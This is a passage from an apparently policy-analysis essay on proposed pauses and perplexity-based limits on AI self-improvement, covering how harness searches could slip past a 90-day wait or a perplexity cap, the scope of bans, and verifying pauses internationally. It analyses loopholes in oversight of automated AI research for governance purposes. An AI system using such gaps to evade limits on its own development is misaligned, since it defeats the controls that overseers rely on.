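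During the 90-day wait, a laboratory could not use the new model to search for a better research agent if that search counts as helping to build the next model, but it could still use an older model. Meta-Harness tried about 60 harnesses in a few hours, so an older model could test thousands before the wait ended. If one of them made the older model as useful for research as the new one, the laboratory would avoid much of the delay. A rule that also applied to large gains from a new harness would prevent this, but officials would have to measure those gains.

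The delay would also give evaluators time to run their own harness searches and find out what the new model can do under good conditions, though a better harness might still appear after the 90 days are up.

METR's central estimate is that 90 days now bring about as much progress as six months did before October 2025. Laboratories would therefore lose more from the wait than its length suggests, which gives them a strong reason to argue about what counts as a "much stronger" model.

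### Limits measured by perplexity

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only with adequate safeguards. The suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist recommends in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for comparing developers' models and informing shared safety standards.

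Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. The model goes through a test text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average of how surprising the actual tokens were:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L(\theta)}$$

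$\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of the test text and $N$ is the number of tokens. Suppose a model gives the next three tokens of a phone bill probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their product is 0.1, so the loss is $\ln(10)/3$, or about 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

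OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76.

A limit on perplexity would cover one important result of automated research that a compute cap misses. If an agent finds a better pretraining method, a laboratory can reach a lower loss, and therefore a lower perplexity, with the same number of operations.

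It would not cover a harness. The formula contains only the weights and a fixed test text, with no place for the tools, the memory or the agent's loop. If $H$ is the old harness and $H'$ the new one, then

$$L(\theta; H') = L(\theta; H) = L(\theta)$$

even if the agent's score on a benchmark doubles. The harness in *Schema*, for example, would have left the models' perplexity exactly as it was. A prompt placed in front of the test text could change the probabilities, but the proposal is to measure the raw model on the text alone.

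Perplexity also doesn't measure the effects of training after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, Kaplan (2026) reported Anthropic's own figures and welcomed shared measures, but noted that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief cites an example from Kaplan's data in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan thinks a cap on pretraining alone would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each laboratory also tests on its own code, so their figures are not comparable.

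Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came after pretraining. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity a useful measure, especially for comparing models from the same family.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap by comparing 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 percent of the 13.3-point annual trend for the best open models. If the same holds for the leading laboratories, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. A laboratory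 at its cap would also have a stronger incentive to search for better harnesses, so progress might be faster than this estimate.

Pachocki's proposal already allows limits based on loss together with other measurements, so the companies could add a test of AI research ability in the best available harness. This would at least detect the improvements that perplexity leaves out.

### Would a ban cover everyday software?

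Lorica asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. A spam filter that retrains every night on messages users mark as junk improves itself in an ordinary sense, and so does a billing agent that records which refunds went wrong. A broad ban could make both illegal, or at least force their owners to get legal advice.

One reply is that the bills are aimed at advanced AI. Casar says the pause would not apply to all AI systems, and Khanna's agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Focusing on those four companies would spare the phone company, but it would also leave out other developers of general-purpose agents, such as Prime Intellect, which released Prime Agent.

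IFP would limit policies to activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. Under that test, the spam filter and the billing agent would not be restricted because of their purpose, but the laboratory's research agent could be, even though it may use the same optimizer. Purpose seems a more useful test than self-modification, because the billing agent and the research agent both modify themselves. It also requires more judgment from officials, since a general coding agent can serve both purposes.

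### Would a ban help rivals?

The other common objection is that a country that restricts its own laboratories will fall behind one that does not. President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Companies also risk falling behind, on a smaller scale. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's pause in training and evaluating its top models in September came at "a real competitive cost".

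Casar replies that no other industry relies for its safety rules on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against letting the companies decide, but it does not answer the concern about China. The Sanders–Casar bill addresses that concern by requiring the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Khanna wants an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards, along with export controls.

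IFP would extend the American lead through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, so that the United States has time to manage the risks without falling behind. These controls would work better against training than against harness searches, because a search needs little hardware and a country with fewer chips has more reason to get as much as possible out of the models it can already run. The controls would still limit how many agents that country could run after a search.

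An international agreement would face a similar difficulty. Each side may be able to notice the other's large training runs, but a harness search is hard to verify without monitoring the content of inference. A country might therefore accept a shared limit on training but refuse to ban its own laboratories from searching for better research agents. Anthropic supports creating a way to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, and The Decoder describes its proposal as a verifiable pause, but no one has yet built a way to verify a pause in harness searches.
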